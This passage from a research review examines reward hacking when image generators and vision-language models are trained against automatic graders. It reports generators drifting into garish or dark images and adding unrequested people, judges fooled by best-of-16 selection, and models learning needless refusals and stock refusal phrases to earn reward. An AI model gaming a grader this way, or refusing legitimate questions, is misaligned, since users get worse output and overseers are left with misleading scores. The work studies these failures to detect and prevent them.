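The other remedy was to split the question into simpler ones and add up the rewards. For the clock, they asked separately whether the hour hand was a little past the 4, whether the minute hand had reached the 9, and whether the second hand was at the top.

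Writing "4:45" on the face doesn't answer any of these questions. The split probably also makes the search easier, because a picture where only the hour hand is correct now earns part of the reward. This approach requires several calls to the model for every picture, but the researchers found it more robust. They illustrate this with examples and don't report how often either remedy failed. The three questions also don't cover some errors, such as an extra hand on the clock.

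The same method can also improve images. On UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts, it raised the score of a fast version of the generator FLUX.1-dev from 58.2% to 75.6%. A different vision-language model scored the images, so the gain can't come only from quirks unique to the model that supplied the reward. But the two models could share a bias toward written text or some other feature.

### Scores that rise while the pictures get worse

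The clearest examples from training involve learned preference models. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images per prompt at each step.

When HPSv2 supplied the reward, its score rose throughout training, even though the images collapsed into garish, over-saturated colours at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the score rose steadily while the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

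*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern and offers a reason why pushing for higher scores is risky. The researchers generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score reached differed from prompt to prompt. Suppose good pictures of a sunset can reach 0.9, but good pictures of a car park can only reach 0.7. A training method that aims for 0.9 on both will keep pushing the car park's score past 0.7, where any further gain has to come from changes that don't improve the picture. However, the experiment used only 50 images per prompt from one generator, so the true limits may be higher than the scores it found.

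GRPO has a similar problem, even though it doesn't aim for a fixed score. In any group whose scores differ, some images score above the group's average, and training reinforces them even when all the images are already good.

### Illusory advantage

Wang and colleagues blame the collapse on GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If three images generated from the same prompt score 3.50, 3.51 and 3.52, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, the same as if they had scored 1, 2 and 3.

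Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.008 in the first group and 0.82 in the second, so it magnifies each difference a hundred times more in the first. Preference models often give nearly identical scores to similar images from the same prompt, which makes the standard deviation very small.

If the preference model consistently scores darker images 0.01 higher, training magnifies that difference and pushes toward darker images every time. Random score differences wouldn't turn every picture dark, even when magnified, because they would mostly cancel out across groups.

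The magnification may also explain why reward hacking starts late. Early on, the images in a group differ in obvious ways, and those differences dominate the scores. Once most of the images are good, small biases account for more of the remaining differences in score.

Wang and colleagues point out that HPSv2's scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and that training on HPSv2 went wrong sooner. That fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only two preference models, which differ in many other ways.

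### Rewarding wins instead of scores

Their remedy is to compare images with each other. A pairwise preference model, UnifiedReward-Think, looks at every pair in the group and picks the better image. Each image's reward is its win rate:

win rate = comparisons won / (number of images in the group − 1)

GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages as usual. A group of eight images requires 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. In a timing test, this increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

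Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are spread between 0 and 1 instead of bunched together. This can't be the full explanation, because GRPO divides by the spread whether it uses scores or win rates. The images that scored 3.50, 3.51 and 3.52 would have win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, which again give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

Win rates do make a difference when one image scores much higher than the others. The next table adds a fourth image like this and assumes that the higher-scoring image always wins.

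| Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 3.51 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 3.52 | −0.32 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 3.60 | +1.70 | 1 | +1.34 |

An image's advantage grows with its lead over the others when it is calculated from scores, but not when it is calculated from win rates, which count only whether the image beats each of the others. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 2.65 with scores and 1.53 with win rates if there are no ties. Win rates therefore reduce what an image can gain from extremely saturated colours, though it still gains something if the preference model favours saturation.

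Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates, to separate the effect of win rates from that of the new preference model. The table compares all the versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompted judge, scores UniGenBench, and an object detector scores GenEval. Both benchmarks mainly check whether the image matches its prompt. The last three columns are automatic measures of quality or human preference that weren't used in training.

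| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
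| UnifiedReward-Think, win rates | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Turning the scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images but added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came with the switch to a model that compares images directly, so most of the measured gain may be due to a better preference model.

The version in the HPSv2 row scored higher than the original on all three quality measures in the table, but it followed prompts less well, and Wang and colleagues describe its images as over-saturated. PickScore, like HPSv2, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the two may both give vivid colours higher scores. A developer who used these measures as an independent check would have concluded that training had improved the images.

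For the same reason, the top quality scores in the last row don't prove that those images look best. The example images support the claim, since they keep FLUX's original style, but the paper reports no human ratings of the trained models' images. People checked only the UniGenBench judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 test questions about images.

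The method was robust to random errors. Reversing 10% of the comparisons at random during training lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9.

### A prompted judge that supplies the reward

Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, also used win rates as the reward, but they prompted Gemini 3 Flash to act as the judge. It compared each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

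The researchers kept the image generator fixed and trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to choose the settings for each picture, such as the wording of the prompt at each stage and how strictly the generator should follow it. They argue that this limits reward hacking because the pictures can't move far from what the generator would normally produce.

They tested the method with the same judge and with people. The table gives the method's win rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 against the default settings and against SAP, an earlier method that uses a language model to split the prompt into stages. The table also includes HPSv3, which didn't supply the reward for this version.

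| Prompts and opponent | Gemini 3 Flash | People | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory prompts, SAP | 64.6% | 53.7% | 57.3% |
| Contradictory prompts, default settings | 66.5% | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary requests, SAP | 62.7% | 54.3% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary requests, default settings | 60.1% | 55.8% | 52.1% |

The new method won every comparison with both Gemini and people as judges, but its average win rate was 63.5% with Gemini and 55.8% with people. Its lead over an even split was less than half as large when people judged.

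This gap could mean that the language model had learned Gemini's particular preferences, but inconsistent human choices could also produce a similar gap. If each person picked the truly better image 70% of the time, a true win rate of 63.5% would appear as about 55%. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same comparison before training or having several people judge each pair. Under either explanation, the judge's figure poorly predicts how often a user would notice an improvement.

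### People nobody asked for

Over-saturation is easy to see in a single picture, but other changes only become obvious when someone looks at many pictures or compares a picture with its prompt.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a preference model that scores images as latents, the compressed form many generators work in. This saves a lot of computation because the latent doesn't have to be turned into a full picture first. They trained the model on about 800,000 human comparisons. It agreed with people on 71.5% of pairs across four test sets, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3, the best model they tested.

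They then used it as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version of GRPO. By step 780, two habits had appeared:

- The generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. Liu and colleagues noticed that the preference model tends to give higher scores to images with people in them.
- Pictures drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style.

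Neither habit makes a picture look broken. A street with a woman in the foreground may be more attractive than an empty one, and people comparing the two might well choose it. The preference model may have learned the bias from such choices, although Liu and colleagues don't trace its source. The bias is a problem when a user asks for an empty street and gets one with a woman in it.

The researchers tracked PickScore, which wasn't part of the reward, and found that it first rose with the reward but later levelled off or fell. An outside preference model gave some warning here, unlike in the HPSv2 experiment, perhaps because Liu and colleagues' model is built on an image generator and has less in common with PickScore. A shorter run might have looked safe. In a separate 150-step experiment with a different training method, both scores rose together and the researchers saw no obvious hacking.

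Some researchers recommend limiting how far training can move the generator, for example with a KL penalty. Such limits made their training more stable and delayed the onset of reward hacking, but the researchers don't claim to have prevented it.

### Adding a second reward

Liu and colleagues also found that their preference model often favours an attractive image that departs slightly from the prompt over a plainer one that follows it exactly. They recommend adding a reward that checks the image against the prompt. Lim and Gandelsman report the same weakness in HPSv3, which they decided not to use as their main reward.

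The evidence suggests that combining rewards helps but isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues added a CLIP reward to HPSv2, the UniGenBench score rose from 58.8 to 61.8, slightly above the original generator's. The combination reduced the over-saturation but didn't eliminate it. This is to be expected when the two scores are added together, because CLIP mainly measures whether the image matches the prompt. A red bus in lurid colours may lose little or nothing on CLIP while it gains on HPSv2.

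Adding CLIP to the win-rate reward raised the UniGenBench score from 69.5 to 70.0 but slightly lowered all the automatic quality measures. Wang and colleagues saw no obvious hacking in this version.

In another test of their search, Sabour and colleagues combined four rewards (PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore), and the GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.79. GenEval scores images with an object detector that wasn't part of the reward, so the images probably contained more of what the prompts asked for. It doesn't measure whether the images looked natural.

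A second reward only protects against changes that lower its score. Many checks of whether an image matches its prompt may miss unrequested people. For example, questions drawn from the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk" would cover whether there is a lighthouse and whether it is dusk, and a picture with a smiling stranger in front of the lighthouse would pass both. Detecting the stranger requires asking whether the picture contains anything important that isn't in the prompt.

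## Can a judge be fooled by selection alone, without training?

Selection alone can fool a judge, at least in part. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared single images from a trained generator with images from an untrained one that an MLLM had picked as the best of 16. People found the trained generator's images correct more often, but a different MLLM, acting as judge, rated the two about equal. The judge had passed many wrong images that the first MLLM had picked.

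### One trained image against the best of 16

The untrained generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The trained one was a public version of the same model that other researchers had trained with a form of GRPO. They computed the reward with GenEval's object detector and used CLIP to identify colours.

Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts in GenEval's style, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". Of these, 79 specify a position. The trained generator learned from prompts built on the same templates, so the new prompts may favour it.

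Three other models had separate jobs:

- **The picker**, InternVL3.5-8B, chose among the 16 images. It scored each image separately with the VQAScore question, and the image with the highest probability of "yes" won.
- **The MLLM judge**, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. An image passed only if every answer was right.
- **The detector judge** applied GenEval's rules to the objects found by OWLv2, a detector that had played no part in the training. It checked colours with the same CLIP classifier as the training reward.

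Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote a time-stamped plan, kept in a private repository, that fixed the picker, the number of images and one main test. In that test, an image counted as correct only if both judges passed it.

By this rule, best-of-16 was correct on 58.8% of prompts and the trained generator on 68.0%, a gap of 9.3 points when calculated before rounding. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in the choice of prompts, ran from 5.7 to 12.8 points. The gap was nearly the same with the detector judge alone, but with the MLLM judge alone, best-of-16 led by 2.0 points, which could have been chance. Because the result depended on which judge was used, Bhatnagar asked people to judge.

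### What people saw in the same images

For each prompt, people labelled one image selected by best-of-16 and one random image from the trained generator, 796 images in all. They marked each statement in the prompt, such as "the laptop is green", as true or false, without knowing which generator had made the image. Two researchers labelled 636 images, and a third person labelled the rest. None of the three was an author or knew the study's hypotheses. Most images have only one person's labels, but when the two researchers labelled the same 100 images, they agreed on 98.

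| Judged by | Best-of-16 correct | Trained generator correct | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 (−10.3 to −0.8) |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 (−15.6 to −6.0) |
| MLLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 (−3.3 to +4.3) |

Selection improved the images. In a later check, people found a random image from the untrained generator correct on 58.0% of prompts, about 12 percentage points lower than for the selected images. But the MLLM judge wrongly rated the selected images as highly as the trained generator's.

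### How false passes hid the gap

A judge's score is made up of the correct images it passes and the wrong images it passes. The MLLM judge passed 95.0% of the correct images from both sides. But it also passed 34.7% of the wrong selected images, compared with 18.8% of the trained generator's wrong images:

- Selected images: 0.704 × 0.950 + 0.296 × 0.347 = about 77.1%
- Trained generator's images: 0.759 × 0.950 + 0.241 × 0.188 = about 76.6%

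The effect is easier to see by counting whole images. People found 280 of the selected images correct and 302 of the trained generator's. The judge rejected correct images at about the same rate in both sets, 14 of the selected ones and 15 of the trained generator's. But it passed 41 of the 118 wrong selected images and only 18 of the trained generator's 96 wrong ones. Those 23 extra false passes closed the 22-image gap, and the judge passed 307 selected images in total and 305 from the trained generator.

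The judge would have distorted the comparison much less if it had been equally lenient towards both sets. If it had passed 18.8% of the wrong images in each, the selected images would have scored about 72.4%, still 4.2 points behind the other set.

### Why selected mistakes are harder to catch

The picker scored each selected image above 15 others. If a selected image contains a mistake, the picker probably missed it, and a similar judge may miss it too.

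Suppose a prompt asks for a mouse to the left of a bowl. The generator gets this right in 5% of its images, puts the mouse inside the bowl in 15% and omits the mouse in 80%. The picker always notices a missing mouse but can't tell the other two kinds of image apart.

| Image | Share of random images | Share of images picked from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 24% |
| Mouse inside the bowl | 15% | 73% |
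| No mouse | 80% | 3% |

A judge with the same weakness would pass 16% of the incorrect images in a random sample but 96% of the incorrect images among those selected. Selection makes correct images nearly five times as common, but the judge would rate 97% of the selected images as correct. An audit on random images would not have revealed how badly the judge would do on selected ones.

Bhatnagar's explanation for the judge's false passes is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two sets of mistakes come from different generators. The results by prompt type imply that 40 of the 118 wrong images selected from the untrained generator were for prompts that specify a position, compared with 11 of the trained generator's 96 wrong images. If MLLM judges are bad at checking positions, they would pass more of the untrained generator's mistakes even without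 selection.

The judge's whole net error in this check comes from the position prompts. On those 79 prompts, people found 29 more correct images from the trained generator than among the selected images, while the judge found only 5 more. On the other 319 prompts, people and the judge both found 7 more correct images among the selected ones. Separating the two causes would require the judge's false pass rate on random images from the untrained generator, which Bhatnagar doesn't report.

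MLLM judges can also narrow the gap between two image generators without any selection. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether judges could count objects and parts of objects in generated images. People put the generator Qwen-Image-2512 ahead of FLUX.2-dev by 25.4 points. All 20 combinations of judge and instructions shrank this lead, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. FLUX.2-dev often drew traffic lights that people rejected as unsuitable for counting, and several judges scored those images about 75 points higher than people did.

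Li and colleagues also tried two stronger judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on images of clovers and traffic lights. The judges' agreement with people was still modest (κ = 0.52 and 0.43, respectively). On clovers whose leaflets people could count reliably, GPT-5.5 gave the right number only 60% of the time.

In *Calibrate What You SHIP*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of choosing an image. Their system generated up to 16 images for a prompt and released the first one that passed a threshold set by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen3-VL-8B then measured each image's loss, from 0 for a perfect match with the prompt to 1 for a complete failure.

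Random images that passed the threshold had an average loss of 0.211, compared with 0.310 for the released images. Nearly all of the increase came from hard prompts. A hard prompt rarely produces a passing image in one attempt but is much more likely to produce one in 16, so hard prompts make up a larger share of the released images. The choice of image within a prompt changed the loss by −0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero.

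That result seems to count against the selection effect, but it depends on Qwen3-VL-8B, which passed a third of the wrong images selected in Bhatnagar's experiment. If the model misses the mistakes that selection favours, the result would also understate the harm from selection.

### A second draw and three MLLM judges

Bhatnagar decided on the first human check only after seeing the automatic judges disagree, so a second check followed its own plan, fixed before the images were sampled. It used a new random sample from the same stored images, but 140 of the 398 selected images had also been in the first check.

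People now put the selected images 6.5 points behind (2.0 to 11.1), while the MLLM judge put them 3.5 points ahead. Averaged over both checks, the judge's comparison was 8.0 points too favourable to the selected images (4.6 to 11.6).

The picker and the MLLM judge both contain a Qwen3 language model, so this result could have been specific to that model family. Bhatnagar therefore added two judges after the main analysis. Idefics3-8B comes from another group and is built on Llama 3.1. Qwen3-VL-32B is from the same family as the original judge but is four times as large. The table shows the percentage of wrong images that each judge passed.

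| Judge | Selected, first check | Trained generator, first check | Selected, second check | Trained generator, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7 | 18.8 | 40.9 | 6.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2 | 17.7 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1 | 14.6 | 35.7 | 7.9 |

All three judges passed wrong images far more often when the images had been selected. For Idefics3-8B, the difference was 14.5 points in the first check (interval 3.2 to 25.6) and 25.5 in the second (16.0 to 35.1). For Qwen3-VL-32B, it was 18.5 points (7.8 to 28.9) and 27.8 (18.2 to 37.6). The intervals are wide because each check contains only about 200 wrong images.

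Both added judges gave smaller gaps than people did. Idefics3-8B put the selected images 3.8 points behind in the first check and 0.8 in the second, while the larger Qwen judge put them 1.5 and 0.8 points behind. Idefics3-8B's overall error was clear only in the second check, partly because it also missed more of the correct selected images, which offset some of its false passes.

Making the original judge stricter didn't help much. In the second check, Bhatnagar raised the probability required to pass an image from 0.5 to 0.82, the threshold that best matched earlier human labels. The judge still passed 40.0% of the wrong selected images and 5.6% of the trained generator's wrong images.

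People and the MLLM judge still disagreed when a larger, 38B version of the picker chose from the same batches in the second check. People put its choices only 2.3 points behind the trained generator (from 7.0 behind to 2.5 ahead), while the judge put them 7.3 points ahead (3.5 to 11.3). A developer with only the judge's result would have reported a clear win for best-of-16.

### Shared mistakes across model families

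Evidence from text tasks also suggests that a judge from another model family is a weak safeguard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

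If the nine models' errors had been independent, except that the same items were difficult for all of them, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

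effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × φ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at a φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

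Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judge, even with the vendors' more capable models.

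These results are from text, and Bhatnagar's MLLM judges are all small open models. It is still unknown whether leading models of late 2026 would accept as many of the selected images that are wrong.

### Larger batches and weaker pickers

In principle, drawing more images gives the picker more chances to find one that fools it, but Bhatnagar saw little sign of this within the tested range. When both judges had to pass an image, accuracy rose from 58.8% with 16 images to 60.3% with 32. On the prompts with objects the training reward didn't cover, it peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 points lower at 32.

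The bigger problem was that the picker often missed correct images. By the same rule, the batch of 16 contained a correct image for 75.6% of prompts, but the picker chose one for only about three-quarters of those prompts. On position prompts, the untrained generator often produced no correct image to pick. A person who looked through eight of its images found a correct one for only 52% of position prompts, while a single image from the trained generator was correct for 92%.

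Some pickers fail for the simpler reason that image order affects their choices. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had models choose among images for 300 prompts about different cultures and compared their choices with human ratings. A 4B model barely beat random choice. It picked the first image shown in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance, and reordering the images changed its choice on 60% of prompts. An 8B model had almost no such bias. Bhatnagar's picker scored each image separately, so the order couldn't affect it.

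Picking from a batch is also harder than comparing two outputs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for text-based research agents, asked judges to find one verified answer among four to seven flawed alternatives. They did worse than on single pairs, which is expected because a judge that is right in 80% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the correct answer above all five of five alternatives only 33% of the time.

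### The detector judge's opposite error

The detector judge exaggerated the trained generator's lead because it missed more of the correct selected images. In the first human check, it passed 89.7% of the trained generator's correct images, missing 31, but only 78.9% of the correct selected images, missing 59. False passes had a much smaller effect. The judge passed 9.4% of the trained generator's wrong images and 13.6% of the wrong selected ones.

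Most of the difference came from the 167 prompts that ask for a colour. On those, the detector judge passed 81.8% of the trained generator's correct images and 60.7% of the correct selected images. On the other prompts, the difference was 4.8 points.

One possible cause is the CLIP colour classifier, which the judge shares with the training reward. When Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a separately trained classifier, the difference on colour prompts fell only from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check, but from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. The shared classifier therefore explains at most part of the difference. Training may have taught the generator to produce colours that this kind of check detects easily, but Bhatnagar didn't test that.

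The training reward was even more uneven. On the 258 prompts whose objects it can recognise, it put the trained generator 16.7 points ahead in the first check, compared with 5.8 points in people's judgments.

The evidence of overall error is weaker for the detector judge than for the MLLM judge. The detector judge overstated the gap by 5.3 points in the first check (0.8 to 9.8) and by 3.8 in the second, and the second result could be due to chance. After Bhatnagar corrected for the false positives that come from running many tests, the MLLM judge's error in the first check was still significant, but the detector judge's was not. The difference in how many correct images the detector judge passed did remain significant.

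Requiring both judges to pass an image kept false passes low, at 11.0% of the wrong images among those selected and 7.3% of the wrong images from the trained generator. But the rule still failed any image that the detector judge wrongly rejected, and it put the selected images 10.1 points behind the trained generator's, nearly twice the gap that people saw.

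## Under what conditions does training exploit an automatic grader?

Training exploits a grader most readily when the reward doesn't depend on what a response says. It also does so more readily with small models and borderline questions. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) provides the broadest evidence on images. It varied the reward, the model's size, the questions and the training algorithm. Its main weakness is that it used a multimodal large language model from the same family as the trained models to identify reward hacking.

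### Answering or refusing

The main experiments give the model questions about images, and it should either answer or refuse each one. A benign example might be an image of a kitchen with a question about what the small knife is for. A risky one might be an image of the same knife with a request for help hurting someone. The questions come from four public safety benchmarks, and a language model, Qwen3.5-397B, sorted them into benign, risky and ambiguous. The standard test set has 239 benign questions and 81 risky ones.

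The researchers used Qwen3-VL-Instruct models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 2,400 example responses, which gave them a baseline. They then trained it with GRPO on 649 other questions, using one of three rewards:

- **Outcome only.** The grader searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with the question's label. Refusing a risky question earns 3 points and answering it costs 3. Answering a benign question earns 1.5 points and refusing it costs 1.5.
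- **Answer-aware.** The grader gives less weight to the decision to answer or refuse, and adds up to 3 points for words that also appear in a reference answer.
- **Evidence-aware.** The grader also adds up to 0.75 points for naming things on a list of what the image shows. It deducts up to 1.6 points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference.

None of these graders looks at the image during training. All three also deduct 0.01 points per word.

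The outcome-only reward has two obvious weaknesses. On a benign question, a wrong answer earns the same 1.5 points as a right one. If all eight responses in a group answer the question, their rewards usually differ only because of length, so GRPO reinforces the shorter ones.

The reward also favours refusing when in doubt. Refusing a risky question scores 6 points more than answering it, while answering a benign question scores 3 points more than refusing it, so refusing has the higher expected score whenever the chance that the question is risky exceeds one in three. In the training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so, leaving length aside, a model that refused every question would average +0.12 points per question, and one that answered every question would average −0.12.

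### Measuring the damage

The evaluator that the researchers call an oracle is itself an MLLM judge, Qwen3-VL-235B. It receives the image, the question, the risk label and a reference response. It labels a response as hacking if, for example, the response refuses needlessly or gives a generic answer. In a separate comparison, it scores responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10.

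The paper derives four measures from these verdicts. Here are five invented questions to show how they work.

| Question | Reward, before → after | Oracle's score, before → after | Hacking after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 → 1.4 | 8 → 3 | Yes |
| B | −3.0 → 3.0 | 2 → 8 | No |
| C | 0.9 → 1.3 | 3 → 3 | Yes |
| D | 1.2 → 1.2 | 7 → 7 | No |
| E | 1.3 → 1.1 | 6 → 7 | No |

- **Reward hacking rate.** The share of all responses that the oracle labels as hacking. Here it is 2 of 5, or 40%.
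- **Newly rewarded failure rate.** The same share, but only among responses whose reward rose. Those are A, B and C, so it is 2 of 3, or 67%.
- **Reward-oracle gap.** The average change in the oracle's score, here +0.4. Despite the name, the formula doesn't include the reward.
- **Worse rate.** The share of responses whose oracle score fell. Only A's did, so it is 20%.

A second rate higher than the first doesn't support the paper's conclusion that training "actively creates" failures, because the measure depends on whether the reward rose, not on whether the earlier response was acceptable. In the example, 67% exceeds 40%, but A is the only new failure. C was just as bad before training, and its reward might have risen only because it became shorter.

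The excess shows that the reward's gains go disproportionately to bad responses, which is a useful warning, but counting new failures would require labelling the earlier responses too. A reward can also be flawed without producing an excess. If every response's reward rises, the two rates are equal by definition, even if every response is a failure.

The paper reports an excess for the 2B and 32B models under the first two rewards. The reward-oracle gap and the worse rate are better evidence of harm because they compare each response with the earlier one.

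### Reward design and model size

The table gives the reward hacking rate on the standard test set, in percent.

| Model | Outcome only | Answer-aware | Keyword-checked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Adding the reference answer reduced hacking at every size, by 17.1 points for the 2B model and 6.4 for the 32B model. Larger models also hacked less, although under the outcome-only reward hacking fell little beyond 8B. These rates were measured only after training, so larger models may do better partly because they gave fewer bad responses before training.

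The worse rate is less encouraging, because under the outcome-only reward 54.9% of the 32B model's responses scored lower than the baseline's, three times the share labelled as hacking. Many responses presumably lost some quality without becoming useless, perhaps because the reward favours short answers. The oracle's score fell by an average of 0.98 for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model.

Under the answer-aware reward, the average change was positive at every size, between +0.01 and +0.48. But 26% to 42% of responses got worse, and a developer who looked only at the average would miss those declines.

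Part of the answer-aware reward's advantage may come from how the oracle grades. This reward trains the model to use the same words as a reference answer by Qwen3.5-397B, and the oracle has access to a reference response when it grades. The oracle might therefore give higher scores to a model that has learned to imitate such references, even where the references are mediocre.

Adding keyword-checked evidence increased hacking by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Each increase is only about 7 to 11 responses out of 320, so any one of them could be chance, but hacking rose at all four sizes. The researchers think models learned to name objects without using them to answer the question. The reward encourages this because its bonus is proportional to the square root of the share of objects named, so a response that names 5 of 20 objects already gets half the bonus.

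But the paper doesn't count how many responses did this, and the deduction for unlisted words might be the cause instead. If the list says "couch" and the response says "sofa", the grader counts the sofa as made up. A model could avoid such deductions by describing less of what it sees.

The researchers also trained the 2B model on chart questions with a reward for format alone. The reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. These ratios exaggerate the gap, because a model that starts at 60% accuracy can't improve 4.7-fold. Accuracy gained per point of reward is more informative, and it was 0.17 for the format-only reward and 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that checked the answer.

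### Ambiguous questions

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers added ambiguous questions, which made up 29% of the training set and 36% of the test set. The 2B model's hacking rate rose under all three rewards:

| Reward | Without ambiguous questions | With ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Keyword-checked evidence | 27.7% | 36.7% |

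The increase persisted in larger models. With the answer-aware reward, the 32B model's rate rose from 11.9% to 15.8%.

The paper attributes the exploitation to the design of the rewards, not the difficulty of the questions. This explanation is convincing for the outcome-only reward, which gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it, even though the reference responses answer the question and add a short safety note.

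This explanation is less convincing for the answer-aware reward, which is higher when the model answers. If the incentive to refuse were the main cause, removing it should have made a large difference, but the 2B model's rate still rose by 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 under the outcome-only reward. Borderline questions may be harder to answer well, or harder for the oracle to judge.

The overall rates don't show whether training on ambiguous questions also damaged the model's responses to clear ones, because the test set includes both. If the hacking rate on the clear questions hadn't changed, the rate on the ambiguous ones would have been about 58% under the outcome-only reward and 40% under the answer-aware one. Reporting the benign and risky questions separately would show whether the damage spread to clear questions.

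### The training algorithm

To compare algorithms, the researchers used a deliberately bad reward. It gives 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. It also penalises long responses and does not depend on whether the question is risky.

They compared GRPO with two alternatives. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other things, changes the limits on how far a single update can shift the model's probabilities.

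GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53% for models with 2B to 8B parameters, and RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. The paper recommends GRPO as the safest choice when the reward may be unreliable.

That advice may not carry over to ordinary judges. The stock refusal is the best response under all three algorithms, and GRPO was the slowest to learn it, so the test partly measures how fast each algorithm learns. Suppose one response in a group of eight is the stock refusal and the others get −1. The refusal's advantage is 6 under RLOO but only 2.65 under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

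But GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards also magnifies a judge's slight preferences, as in the training runs where image generators drifted into garish colours. RLOO leaves those preferences small, so GRPO might be riskier when the judge has subtle biases.

### Flaws the model can find

A flaw in the grader does no harm in training if the model never produces output that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) turns this idea into a prediction and tests it on text-only mathematics.

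They considered 14 kinds of worthless reply, such as a lone "{" or a bare claim to be correct. For each kind, they measured how often the model wrote it before reinforcement learning and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two rates by the number of responses per training step gives what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × how often the model writes the reply × how often the judge accepts it

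Suppose training samples 256 responses per step. If the model writes "{" 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, an average of about 1.5 such responses are rewarded per step. If the model claims to be correct 4% of the time and the judge accepts this 30% of the time, the average is about 3.1. Training should exploit the second flaw first, although the judge accepts the claim half as often.

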